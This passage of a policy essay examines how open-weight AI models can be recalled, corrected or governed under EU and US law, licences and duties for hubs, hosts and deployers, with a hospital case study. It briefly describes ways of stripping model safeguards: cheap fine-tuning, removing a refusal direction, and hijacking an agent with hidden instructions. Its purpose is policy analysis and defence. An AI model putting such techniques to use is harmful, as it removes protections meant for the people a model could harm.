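| Withdraw | Accept no new customers | Delete its files and ask hubs to remove copies |
| Recall | Switch the model off | Ask known holders, inference hosts and cloud companies to stop running it |

Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall could satisfy the law and still leave most copies running. A developer that deleted its files, wrote to every holder it could find and asked inference hosts to stop would have a good defence against a fine, because the Commission must show intent or negligence. One that had not tried to learn who its large deployers were would be in a weaker position, though nobody has tested this.

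The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity. Read literally, the Act wouldn't require a recall to reach these users. This may not matter much when a model is recalled for a defect, if most of the affected people use it through a company. But the recall also wouldn't have to reach a lone individual who wants a model's help with a weapon.

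Article 93 applies only to providers. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's hub is the provider. The Commission therefore couldn't use Article 93 to make the hub delete a mirror. The volunteer who uploaded the mirror probably isn't a provider either, since they didn't develop the model.

### Exemptions for open models

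*Article 53* exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that a model is already transparent when its weights and information about its design and use are public. But the exemption covers information for other companies about the model's limitations, which a deployer would want to know when a fault turns up. And if a foreign developer has no representative, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact about withdrawing a model.

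To qualify, the developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without payment. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires special permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does at 700 million a month. Developers may include safety restrictions if these are proportionate to the risk.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, though theft protection has little use once the weights are public. Under the guidelines, the duty to reduce risks covers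 a model's entire lifecycle, including its use. Providers of open-weight models would have to do most of that work before release.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

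A new provider has to document only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the provider takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold. Its approach exempts nearly everyone who adapts a model for ordinary purposes, such as a hospital that fine-tunes one on its own records.

It also exempts people who make a model more dangerous. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that the riskiest modifications take very little computing power, and cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 of training compromised a model's safeguards. Even modifying a resistant model may take far less computing power than the threshold. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion for the original training. On the same model,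 that is about 1/1,800 of the original computing power, or some 600 times less than the threshold. Merging two models takes almost no training.

A lower threshold could help when an identifiable person or company publishes an "uncensored" version of a model. At present the original developer doesn't control that version, and its publisher may not count as a provider, so the Commission may have nobody to ask for a withdrawal. A lower threshold would have little effect on someone who modifies a model in secret, because that person would ignore the duties anyway.

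The guidelines call the one-third test only "indicative", so a change that used little compute but greatly increased systemic risk might still make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is more definite, saying that modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding.

### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

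The EU's new Product Liability Directive might compensate people harmed by a faulty model, which fines under the AI Act don't do. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Products now include software and AI systems, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

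Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the product is defective because it lacks a software update needed for safety and supplying the update was within the manufacturer's control. A company that doesn't write such an update may have to pay for the resulting harm, even though the directive doesn't require it to write one.

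According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. So an open-weight developer that published a corrected model would probably be in a better legal position than one that did nothing, even if few holders switched to it. This gives developers a reason to keep fixing their models, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act may let the publisher of a free model reduce its duties by abandoning it.

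However, the directive could discourage developers from fixing older models. It covers only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. A developer with a faulty model from 2025 might therefore take on more liability by correcting it than by leaving it alone.

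The EU Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a toy company builds a volunteer's free model into a talking toy, the company can be liable for the toy, but not the volunteer. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for a paid service might not qualify for the exception. Whether weights alone count as software is also uncertain, because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product.

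Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. A company that only runs a model for its own purposes does not, so Gomes is only partly right to expect liability to fall on deployers of modified models.

Even where the directive applies, people can claim only for death, injury, and damage to their private property or data. A company that loses money because a model wrote insecure code can't claim. Most claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, even if people are still running it. The victim of a weapon attack would have to persuade a court that weak safeguards made the model defective, even though it did what the attacker asked.

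EU member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many were making no progress and that draft laws already differed from one another. Jones Day notes that the directive is meant to prevent such differences, since it generally doesn't let countries adopt stricter or looser rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that an official correction moved the start date so that the rules cover products supplied after 8 December. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive directly against a company and may have to use the older national law for the time being.

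### State laws in the United States

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI models mainly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report about it. Letting other people copy or modify a model counts as releasing it, so the law covers open weights.

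SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their approach to catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and large developers that break the rules can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require developers to be able to correct or withdraw a model. If a released model contributed to a disaster, the developer would have to tell the state, but the law doesn't specify what should happen to the copies.

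New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of any covered model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing changes that dropped the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The ban would have done more about irreversible releases than any reporting duty, because it would have applied while the developer still had the only copy.

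An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from starting to train certain models unless they could carry out a "full shutdown". It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's machines, and lawmakers limited the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. A developer that had published its weights could therefore have complied by switching off its own copies.

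SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer had bought enough computing power to train a covered model. This might have stopped some released copies, though not small models on private computers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

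### Licences that ask holders to update

Unlike these laws, licences can in principle impose duties on the people who hold the weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a licence from the OpenRAIL family, which combines free access with restrictions on use. The licence reserves the licensor's right to update the model electronically and to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks its terms. It also requires holders to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Google's original 2024 terms for its Gemma models had similar clauses, and required users to delete all their copies if Google ended the agreement because they had broken it.

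These clauses give the licensor a right but no way to exercise it on downloaded copies. It is also unclear what would count as the latest version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, since Stable Diffusion 2 was trained separately. The clauses may still help with defects, because they give a company that wants to follow its licences another reason to install a correction.

Most of the popular models don't have such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 21.2% referred to a policy on acceptable use. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which let people do almost anything with a model, covered 61.4% of the models.

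The 21.2% figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but the model cards and licences don't mention it. Counting those models would raise the share to about 40%, but Chae and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, since someone who downloads a model may never see a policy published elsewhere.

### Why licence terms seldom bind later holders

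Suppose a developer publishes a model with a rule against using it for scams. A user uploads a copy to another site without the rule, and a second user downloads it from there. The developer could try to enforce the rule against the second user through contract law or copyright law, but both routes are difficult.

A contract generally binds only people who have agreed to it, and the second user never saw the rule. Chae and colleagues point out that US courts have been sceptical even of terms that a website only links to. Some licences, including OpenRAIL, require anyone who passes on the model to pass on the restrictions too. The first user broke that requirement, but this doesn't mean the second user agreed to the restrictions.

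Copyright would be more useful than a contract because it can apply to people who never signed one. But copyright usually requires a human author, and a computer sets a model's weights during training. Chae and colleagues consider weights less likely than ordinary software to have copyright protection, though no court has settled the question. If weights aren't protected, a developer can't use copyright to stop someone from copying or using them.

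Permissive licences can also undermine restrictions on use. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute a model, and lists the conditions for redistribution. A separate policy that forbids certain uses conflicts with those rights, and Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often prevail. They propose a version of Apache 2.0 for AI models that includes the use policy, and a download step that requires people to accept the terms. The step would help with people who download from the official page, but not with those who use a mirror that omits it.

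A developer could also lose its exemption under the AI Act by imposing stricter terms. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns of this risk for terms that restrict how others may modify an open-source model. The Commission's guidelines allow proportionate safety terms, but a general duty to install every update might exceed what they allow, since holders are supposed to be free to use and change the model as they like.

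A developer also has to discover that someone is breaking the terms, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine. A company that openly sells a service based on the model is much easier to find and has a business to lose, so a letter from the developer's lawyers may be enough to make it comply. A licence is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack with a weapon, because they are already prepared to commit far more serious offences.

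## What model hubs and deployers could be required to do

Existing rules on AI models put most duties on the developer, who has little control over copies that other people hold. Hubs, inference hosts and companies that run models control some of those copies or how people get them. *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, argues that each group should have duties over whatever it controls. A developer would be responsible for testing a model and deciding to release it, a hub for showing where its files came from, and a company that builds a model into a product for what the model can do in that product.

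### Four tests for a workable duty

Control is a good starting point, but a duty also has to work in practice. Four conditions seem necessary:

1. A regulator can identify who has the duty.
2. That person or organisation has the means to comply.
3. Somebody can check whether they did.
4. Complying would reduce a stated harm at a reasonable cost.

If a rule required everyone to replace a faulty model within 30 days, an inference host could easily comply because it controls the machines its models run on. It also advertises its models, so an inspector could check by sending a request to the old one. But nobody knows who has the same model on a laptop, and checking whether they had deleted it would mean searching the laptop.

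A company that sells a product with a model inside is also easy to identify, and inspectors can buy the product and test it. The company can replace the model if the product accepts updates. Organisations that run a model only for their own staff are harder to find. Hospitals and banks already have regulators that can ask to see their records, but regulators may not know that a small firm uses a model to sort its emails.

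A statement of the harm has to say whether it comes from a defect in the model or from a capability that people could misuse. Requiring a hospital to replace a model protects its patients if the model is defective, but it protects hardly anyone if the danger is misuse by others.

### Keeping records and passing on warnings

A deployer can't act on a warning unless it knows which models it runs. A basic record would list each model's exact version, the base model it came from, any later changes and where it is used. The record takes little work to keep, and an inspector can check it against the models running on a few machines.

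Deployers can't always find out where a model came from, though. Chae and colleagues found at least some safety information for 75.2% of the 500 models they examined. But developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether they trained a model on another model's output, so a deployer can't tell whether the new model has inherited the other model's behaviour. More popular models weren't better documented, which suggests that user demand won't solve the problem. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would name the models that shaped each new one.

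Hubs already have some of the tools for this. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that visitors can list all the models labelled with the same base model. Uploaders can also link an old model to a newer version, which puts a banner on the old model's page, according to the *Hub documentation*. If the newer version has also been replaced, the link leads to the latest one.

The hub mostly relies on uploaders to fill in these fields. In *Point to newer version*, victor, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed adding a banner to a model's page, but the change had to wait for someone to accept it. The owner of an abandoned model may never look at such a proposal.

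A law could require large hubs to post a warning themselves once the developer or a recognised security body had confirmed a serious defect. The hub could copy the warning to the page of every model that names the faulty one as its base, and anyone could check that it had done so by visiting the pages. Some warnings would be wrong because the maker of a derivative had already fixed the defect, so makers would need a way to respond. The warnings also wouldn't reach re-uploads that don't name a base model, or people who never return to the page.

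Someone also has to confirm the defects. Drupal has a security team that handles reported flaws, but *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting AI flaws, notes that many cases specific to machine learning have no precedent. A hub could start with defects that outsiders can reproduce with a simple test.

Hubs can restrict access to files as well as label them. When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can make it less visible, ask the owner to control who can download it or make it private, or disable access, according to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*.

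Compliance with a duty to remove dangerous files would be easy to check on the hub's own pages, and removal can deter casual users. It can't do much to stop determined ones, as 404 Media showed when Civitai's users moved models to Hugging Face. Mistaken removals would also harm people who rely on a page. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an unofficial commentary, notes that Hugging Face's policy doesn't specify whether users get notice before the hub suspends their account, or whether they keep access to their files while it reviews a complaint. A legal duty to remove files should settle both points.

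### Replacing a faulty model

Inference hosts would find a duty to replace models easiest, because they routinely retire models, usually for commercial reasons. DeepInfra replaced one image generator because few customers used it, according to the model's page, *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5*. Databricks' *Retired models policy* lists factors in the company's retirement decisions, including a model's popularity, how much customers depend on it, and whether there is a suitable replacement.

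Hosts often give customers little notice before retiring a model. DeepInfra's *Deprecated models* promises at least a week, Nebius' *Deprecated models* usually allows seven days, and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* gives 14 days. Heroku (2026) allowed a month for the models it retired in July, and Databricks allows 30 or 90 days. Microsoft's *Generative AI models maintenance policy* gives six months to customers who have reserved computing capacity for a model. A host that retires unpopular models on a week's notice could hardly argue that it can't meet a deadline for withdrawing a defective one.

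Hosts differ more in what happens after they retire a model. At DigitalOcean, requests to a retired model produce an error message. DeepInfra forwards them to another model, so its customers' applications keep working. This is convenient for someone making pictures as a hobby, but a company that had carefully tested the old model for legal or medical work and missed DeepInfra's email would be relying on a model it had never tested. An error message would have alerted the company but also interrupted the service.

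Bitrix24, which makes business software, has a good compromise. It forwards the request to another model, but the response includes the name of the model that answered and the reason for the switch. Heroku adds a warning to every response in the weeks before it retires a model. Hosts could do both with very little effort, and customers' software could detect the warnings automatically.

Replacements may not last long either. DigitalOcean's list recommends Llama 4 Maverick as a replacement for Llama 3.3, which the company retired on 18 August 2026. It retired Llama 4 Maverick 12 weeks later. It also retired Nemotron 3 Ultra, its suggested replacement for another model, about eight weeks after that model. Customers who followed the advice had to test and switch twice in one autumn. A host that names a replacement should therefore also have to state how long it expects to keep offering the replacement.

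### Safeguards, open access and incident reports

A company that can't replace a model quickly can often reduce the danger with compensating controls. Buytaert gives the example of an AI agent that helps run a website and proposes deleting an article. The website's own software determines whether the agent may delete it, whether anyone can restore it, and whether the deletion is recorded. If attackers found a way to hijack the model with hidden instructions, the company could require a person to approve every deletion without changing the weights.

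Filters can help in the same way. Tse and colleagues recommend them partly because they prevent accidental misuse, even though anyone with the weights can remove them. A deployer that wants protection from a defect has no reason to remove them.

Hubs can have this duty too when they host working tools as well as files. Hugging Face hosts other people's AI tools, called Spaces, which visitors use in a web browser. In a letter that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published in July, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked the company about tests by AI Forensics, a group that investigates technology companies. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a clothed woman in a photo when given a six-word prompt. Of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed signs of checking the images they produced, and none checked what users asked for. AI Forensics also set up its own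 Spaces without advertising them for sexual content, and 73% of the requests they received were sexual.

Hugging Face had reportedly replied that it wasn't technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and Hassan asked whether it had tried. A single filter that works on every Space may be difficult to build, because each Space is a separate program. But the hub could require the makers of image-editing tools to add their own filters, and could run AI Forensics' simple test before it lets a tool rank highly. Either measure would reduce misuse by people who lack the skill or equipment to run a model themselves.

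Closing unauthenticated access, by making people log in before they use a model over the internet, is probably the easiest duty to meet. It often takes changing a single setting, and outsiders can check it with the kind of scan that SentinelLABS used to find exposed machines. Any business should be able to comply. Fining a hobbyist who exposed a home computer by mistake would be harsh, but the internet provider could pass on a warning.

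Most deployers would struggle to report incidents well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, summarises three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It found no agreement on who should monitor a deployed system or who should fix the problems that monitoring finds. No central body receives reports, and each incident database uses its own criteria. Participants also complained that companies have few incentives to report incidents, that monitoring is expensive and that qualified staff are hard to hire.

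Rao and colleagues collected opinions and didn't measure how common these problems are. Still, an organisation can't comply with a reporting duty if it doesn't know what to report or where. A government could begin by requiring organisations to report incidents that injured someone or nearly did to existing regulators. A hospital, for example, could report to the office that already handles its reports of faulty medical devices.

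Naming a retirement date takes little effort and is easy to check, since the deployer only has to write it down. A host would stop serving the model on that date. Other deployers could treat it as a deadline to either replace the model or retest it and approve it for another period. This is less strict than the fixed dates CISA gave US agencies for removing old network equipment, but most old models don't have a known defect.

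The table shows which duties could reasonably meet all four conditions.

| Duty | Model hub | Inference host | Company with a product | Organisation running a model internally | Private individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record models and versions | Yes, for files it stores | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Receive flaw notices | Yes, and post them on model pages | Yes, and tell customers | Yes, and tell users if they need to act | Yes, through a named contact | Voluntary |
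| Replace a faulty model by a deadline | No, but it can label or remove files | Yes | Yes, if the product accepts updates; otherwise recall it or disable the feature | Yes, for serious defects, with time to test | No |
| Add compensating controls | Only for tools it hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |
| Close unauthenticated access | Only for tools and files it has restricted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary, after a warning |
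| Report serious incidents | Yes, for tools it hosts | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone was or could have been hurt | No |
| Name a retirement date | No, but it can display the developer's | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a date for review | No |

Private individuals have almost no duties here because nobody could enforce them. The programs people use to run models could do more good, for instance by keeping outside access off by default and showing warnings about known defects.

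### A defect in a hospital's model

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of how a hospital runs an open-weight model. University Hospital Bonn installed a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025, on a single in-house server cut off from the internet so that patient data couldn't leak. In July 2025, 22 radiologists tried it for a week, using ready-made prompts for ten tasks such as translating or simplifying reports. The hospital later made the system available to its more than 10,000 staff.

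Suppose a similar hospital has fine-tuned a model on its own reports, and the base model is now two years old. Researchers report a serious defect in the base model. When the model shortens a long report, it sometimes drops the word "no", so that "no sign of bleeding" becomes "sign of bleeding". The developer no longer supports the model and won't publish a correction.

The hospital's server has no internet connection, so it can't receive the warning. A staff member has to subscribe to notices about the base model and recognise the model's name when a notice arrives. If the hospital's records list only "report assistant, version 3", or a contractor built the derivative without naming its base, the hospital may never find out. In this example the records are good, and the person responsible sees the notice on the day it appears.

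That same day, the hospital disables the ready-made prompt for shortening reports and tells all users why. Staff could still type the request themselves, so the hospital also starts work on a filter that compares each summary with the original report and flags any missing "no". Until the filter works, doctors write their own summaries. Other tasks can continue once quick tests suggest that the defect doesn't affect them. Translation and simplification need particular care, because a lost "no" could do the same damage there.

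Asking doctors to watch for mistakes wouldn't be enough. In the Bonn trial, radiologists reported no critical errors in six of the ten tasks, including simplifying and translating reports. Three of the 16 who had the model draft conclusions from a scan's findings reported critical errors. But these results include only errors that busy doctors noticed in one week, and a missing "no" in a fluent summary is easy to overlook.

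The hospital also has to look for patients whom the defect has already affected. Bonn's data protection officer set a 30-day limit on keeping chats. A hospital with the same limit could search only the past month's chats. Older reports would still be in patients' files, but staff could find the affected ones only if they had marked which reports the model helped write. Requiring that mark would make sense because it reveals nothing about the chat. If staff find a patient who received the wrong treatment, the hospital tells the patient and reports the incident.

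The hospital could repeat its fine-tuning on a newer model if it has kept the data. Going back to an earlier version of its own model wouldn't help, because that version was built on the same base model. The technical work of switching to a newer model may not take long. Nowak and colleagues designed their system so that the hospital can change the model and keep the security around it, and they point out that newer models such as gpt-oss-120b often need much less hardware.

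Testing the new model will probably take longer. The hospital has to check for the missing "no" and repeat its tests of every other task, since a newer model can be worse at some of them. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on decisions about cancer treatment and found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It recommends re-evaluating every update before it replaces the earlier model in a clinic. The hospital should test the exact compressed file it plans to run and confirm that the server still can't reach the internet, which Bonn has automated tests for.

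After trying the new model on old reports, the hospital can run it alongside the staff's normal work, recording its answers without acting on them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests this "shadow" stage for high-risk uses. For features that directly influence what users do, it suggests a limited rollout, with the conditions for stopping agreed in advance. Together AI's *Serverless deprecation and migration FAQ* also advises customers to switch gradually and keep a fallback. The hospital's fallback should be doctors writing summaries by hand, because the old model has the defect.

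A large hospital may use the same model in dozens of ways. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring such models by capability. The hospital could then have one programme to check the model's summaries across all the departments that rely on them, which would be less work than running a separate programme for each.

Many hospitals may have no earlier results to compare with the new ones. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* reviewed the use of DeepSeek's models in China's top 100 hospitals. Only 21 of 58 deployed models clearly had an assessment beforehand, and hospitals had identified risks and countermeasures for only five. Some of the other 37 may have had unpublished assessments.

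In this example, the hospital might need a day to protect its patients and two or three months to replace the model safely. A single 30-day deadline would leave patients exposed for too long and still not give the hospital enough time to replace the model. A regulator could require controls within two days of a serious warning and a replacement within 90 days, with extensions for hospitals that can show the controls are working. Once the new model is in use, the hospital can remove the old one from the server and keep an archived copy in case it has to explain an old report.

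### Objections

Small organisations may not be able to afford all this. Most of them can't afford to run the largest models anyway. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the eight graphics processors needed to run DeepSeek v3 at about $256,000, not including servers. An organisation with that budget can keep a list of its models and read warnings about them. But many models run on a laptop, and a five-person firm that uses one to sort its emails shouldn't need compliance staff.

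One solution is to base the duties on what could go wrong. The firm could be exempt, while a small clinic that used the same model to summarise patients' records would have to keep a record and respond to serious warnings. The clinic could also rent a model from an inference host and let the host replace it, though the clinic would still have to test the new model. But Buytaert warns that rules only the largest AI companies can meet may leave everyone dependent on a handful of providers, which people use open weights partly to avoid.

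Researchers also worry that replacing models will make experiments impossible to repeat. Solaiman and colleagues count guaranteed access to the same version as a benefit of running a model locally. The duties should therefore cover models that people rely on for real decisions and exempt archives and experiments. Companies retiring models for commercial reasons probably threaten reproducibility more than safety rules would. Open weights reduce that threat because researchers can keep running a model after every host has dropped it.

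A retirement date could also force people to give up an old model that still works. Staff who have used it for two years may know its weaknesses well, and the drop in performance between the two Gemini models shows that a newer model isn't always safer. These are good reasons to let deployers extend the date. But automatic extensions would make the date pointless, so a deployer should have to repeat its tests and confirm that someone is still watching for new defects before getting an extension.

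None of these duties affects a malicious person with a private copy. This is the most serious objection to them, and governments shouldn't present them as protection against that person. The duties can still stop some people from misusing models that run on other people's machines, as a filter on image-editing Spaces would.

### When several organisations share control

Buytaert compares his proposal to the rules on driving. Carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk person who later hurts someone. Each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. This approach is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to do the impossible, such as recalling every copy of a model.

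It is harder to apply when several organisations could have prevented the same harm. With an image-editing Space, the hub runs the website, someone else built the tool and a third party may have trained the model, so each can blame the others. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain who is responsible for what. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The law could reduce confusion by assigning each duty to one organisation in advance. For a Space, that could be the hub, since it can disable any tool on its site and is much easier to find than the tool's maker.

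Organisations can also choose how much control to have. If duties depended only on the control a hub already exercised, a hub that checked nothing would have fewer duties than one that checked carefully. An AI Forensics researcher made a similar point when arguing that Hugging Face's lack of "the means or will to moderate" shouldn't excuse it. It would be better to base duties on the control a company could reasonably have, given its size and the service it offers.

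Only the holder of a private copy has control over it. Buytaert, who generally favours open weights, accepts that if a model made a catastrophe much easier to cause, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control.

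## Deciding on release when the decision cannot be reversed

A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Tse and colleagues call this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. It gives waiting a value it wouldn't have if mistakes were easy to undo, because the developer may learn something that changes its mind.

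### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model would bring users $10 million of benefits a month for two years, or $240 million. There is also a 4% chance that the model has an unnoticed capability for misuse that would cause $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so releasing the model now has an expected net benefit of $40 million.

The developer could instead spend six months on further tests, losing $60 million in benefits. If the tests have a 50% chance of finding the capability when it is there, they have a 2% overall chance of finding it. The developer would then cancel the release, avoiding $5 billion of harm but giving up the remaining $180 million of benefits, a net saving of $4.82 billion. The expected saving from testing is 2% of that, or about $96 million, which is more than the $60 million cost of the delay.

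In general, waiting is better when:

p × d × (L − B) > C

Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, d is the chance that the delay reveals it, L is the harm the capability would cause, B is the benefit still to come after the delay, and C is the benefit lost during the delay.

| Chance that tests find the capability | Average result of releasing now | Average result of waiting six months |
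|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | −$1 million |
| 30% | $40 million | $38 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $76 million |
| 90% | $40 million | $154 million |

The delay is worth its cost only if the tests have at least a 31% chance of finding the capability. Six months spent repeating tests the model has already passed would just cost users money.

The calculation should also count only the harm that this release would add. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, holding this one back might prevent only $500 million of harm. Waiting would then save about $6 million on average and still cost $60 million. A defect usually justifies a shorter delay than a capability that can be misused, because deployers can respond to a defect after release by adding a filter or switching models.

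Nobody can estimate the 4% with much confidence. The developer also has a reason to choose a low figure, because it may lose customers to rivals while it waits, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Thresholds, tiers and stages

Tse and colleagues propose stricter capability thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because published weights are available to everyone from casual users to well-funded teams. Developers should therefore judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning. The framework sorts models into three zones:

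| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone strips the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model while it decides |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends or postpones release |

A model's zone depends partly on how well society could cope with misuse, so a model too dangerous to publish now might be acceptable in two years. But the framework relies more on overall judgement than on fixed numbers, so two developers could easily put the same model in different zones. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't do much except help others prepare.

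*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Most models could stay open. For powerful models with clear scientific value, the report suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank controls access to health data. Researchers could also work in a sandbox, where they use the model without receiving the weights. The sandbox seems safer, since one careless researcher with a download could leak the weights and make the restriction pointless. The report accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

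How well voluntary tiers work also depends on what other companies do. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, but one company's caution may achieve little if another publishes a similar model.

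Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. The staged release gave defenders some time, but researchers could still easily get past the published model's safeguards.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a longer release sequence. Defenders first get early access to a hosted version to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model on the company's machines, vetted safety researchers can study its internals, and the public can use a monitored version. The company publishes the weights last, if at all.

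Hosting the model during the delay lowers the cost of waiting. In the example above, if a hosted version gave users half the benefits during the six months, the delay would cost $30 million instead of $60 million. Ignoring any misuse of the hosted version, the tests would then need only about a 16% chance of finding the capability for the delay to be worthwhile. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in this approach because it runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, but the reasoning also applies to other companies.

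The company acknowledges that anyone given access to help with defence could also misuse the model. It also hasn't settled what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it. Until it does, a developer could treat the stages as a timetable and release the model regardless of the test results.

### The case against restricting open weights

Restricting the release of weights could make AI less safe by holding back research. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights. They found, for instance, that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity can stop it from refusing, which users of a hosted model can't look for.

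Brooks (2025), who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone renting essential technology from a handful of companies. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to trust a host to keep its data confidential. It can also test the model for hidden faults and adapt it to its own work.

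Dependence is a bigger problem for countries that can't train their own models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the total computing performance of the world's large AI clusters. A country without such machines can still adapt a smaller open model, which no foreign government can switch off the way the US government in effect switched off Fable 5.

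Open models also put pressure on prices. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that it is simply competition if customers decide the most advanced closed models aren't worth the extra money.

Brooks would restrict open models only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. This rule is sensible for most technology but works less well when a release is permanent, because the evidence may arrive after the weights are out. In August 2025 Brooks wrote that even the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to maintain for hacking, because GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox. But Brooks would accept requiring outside tests before release and a documented decision, which is fairly close to what supporters of staged release want.

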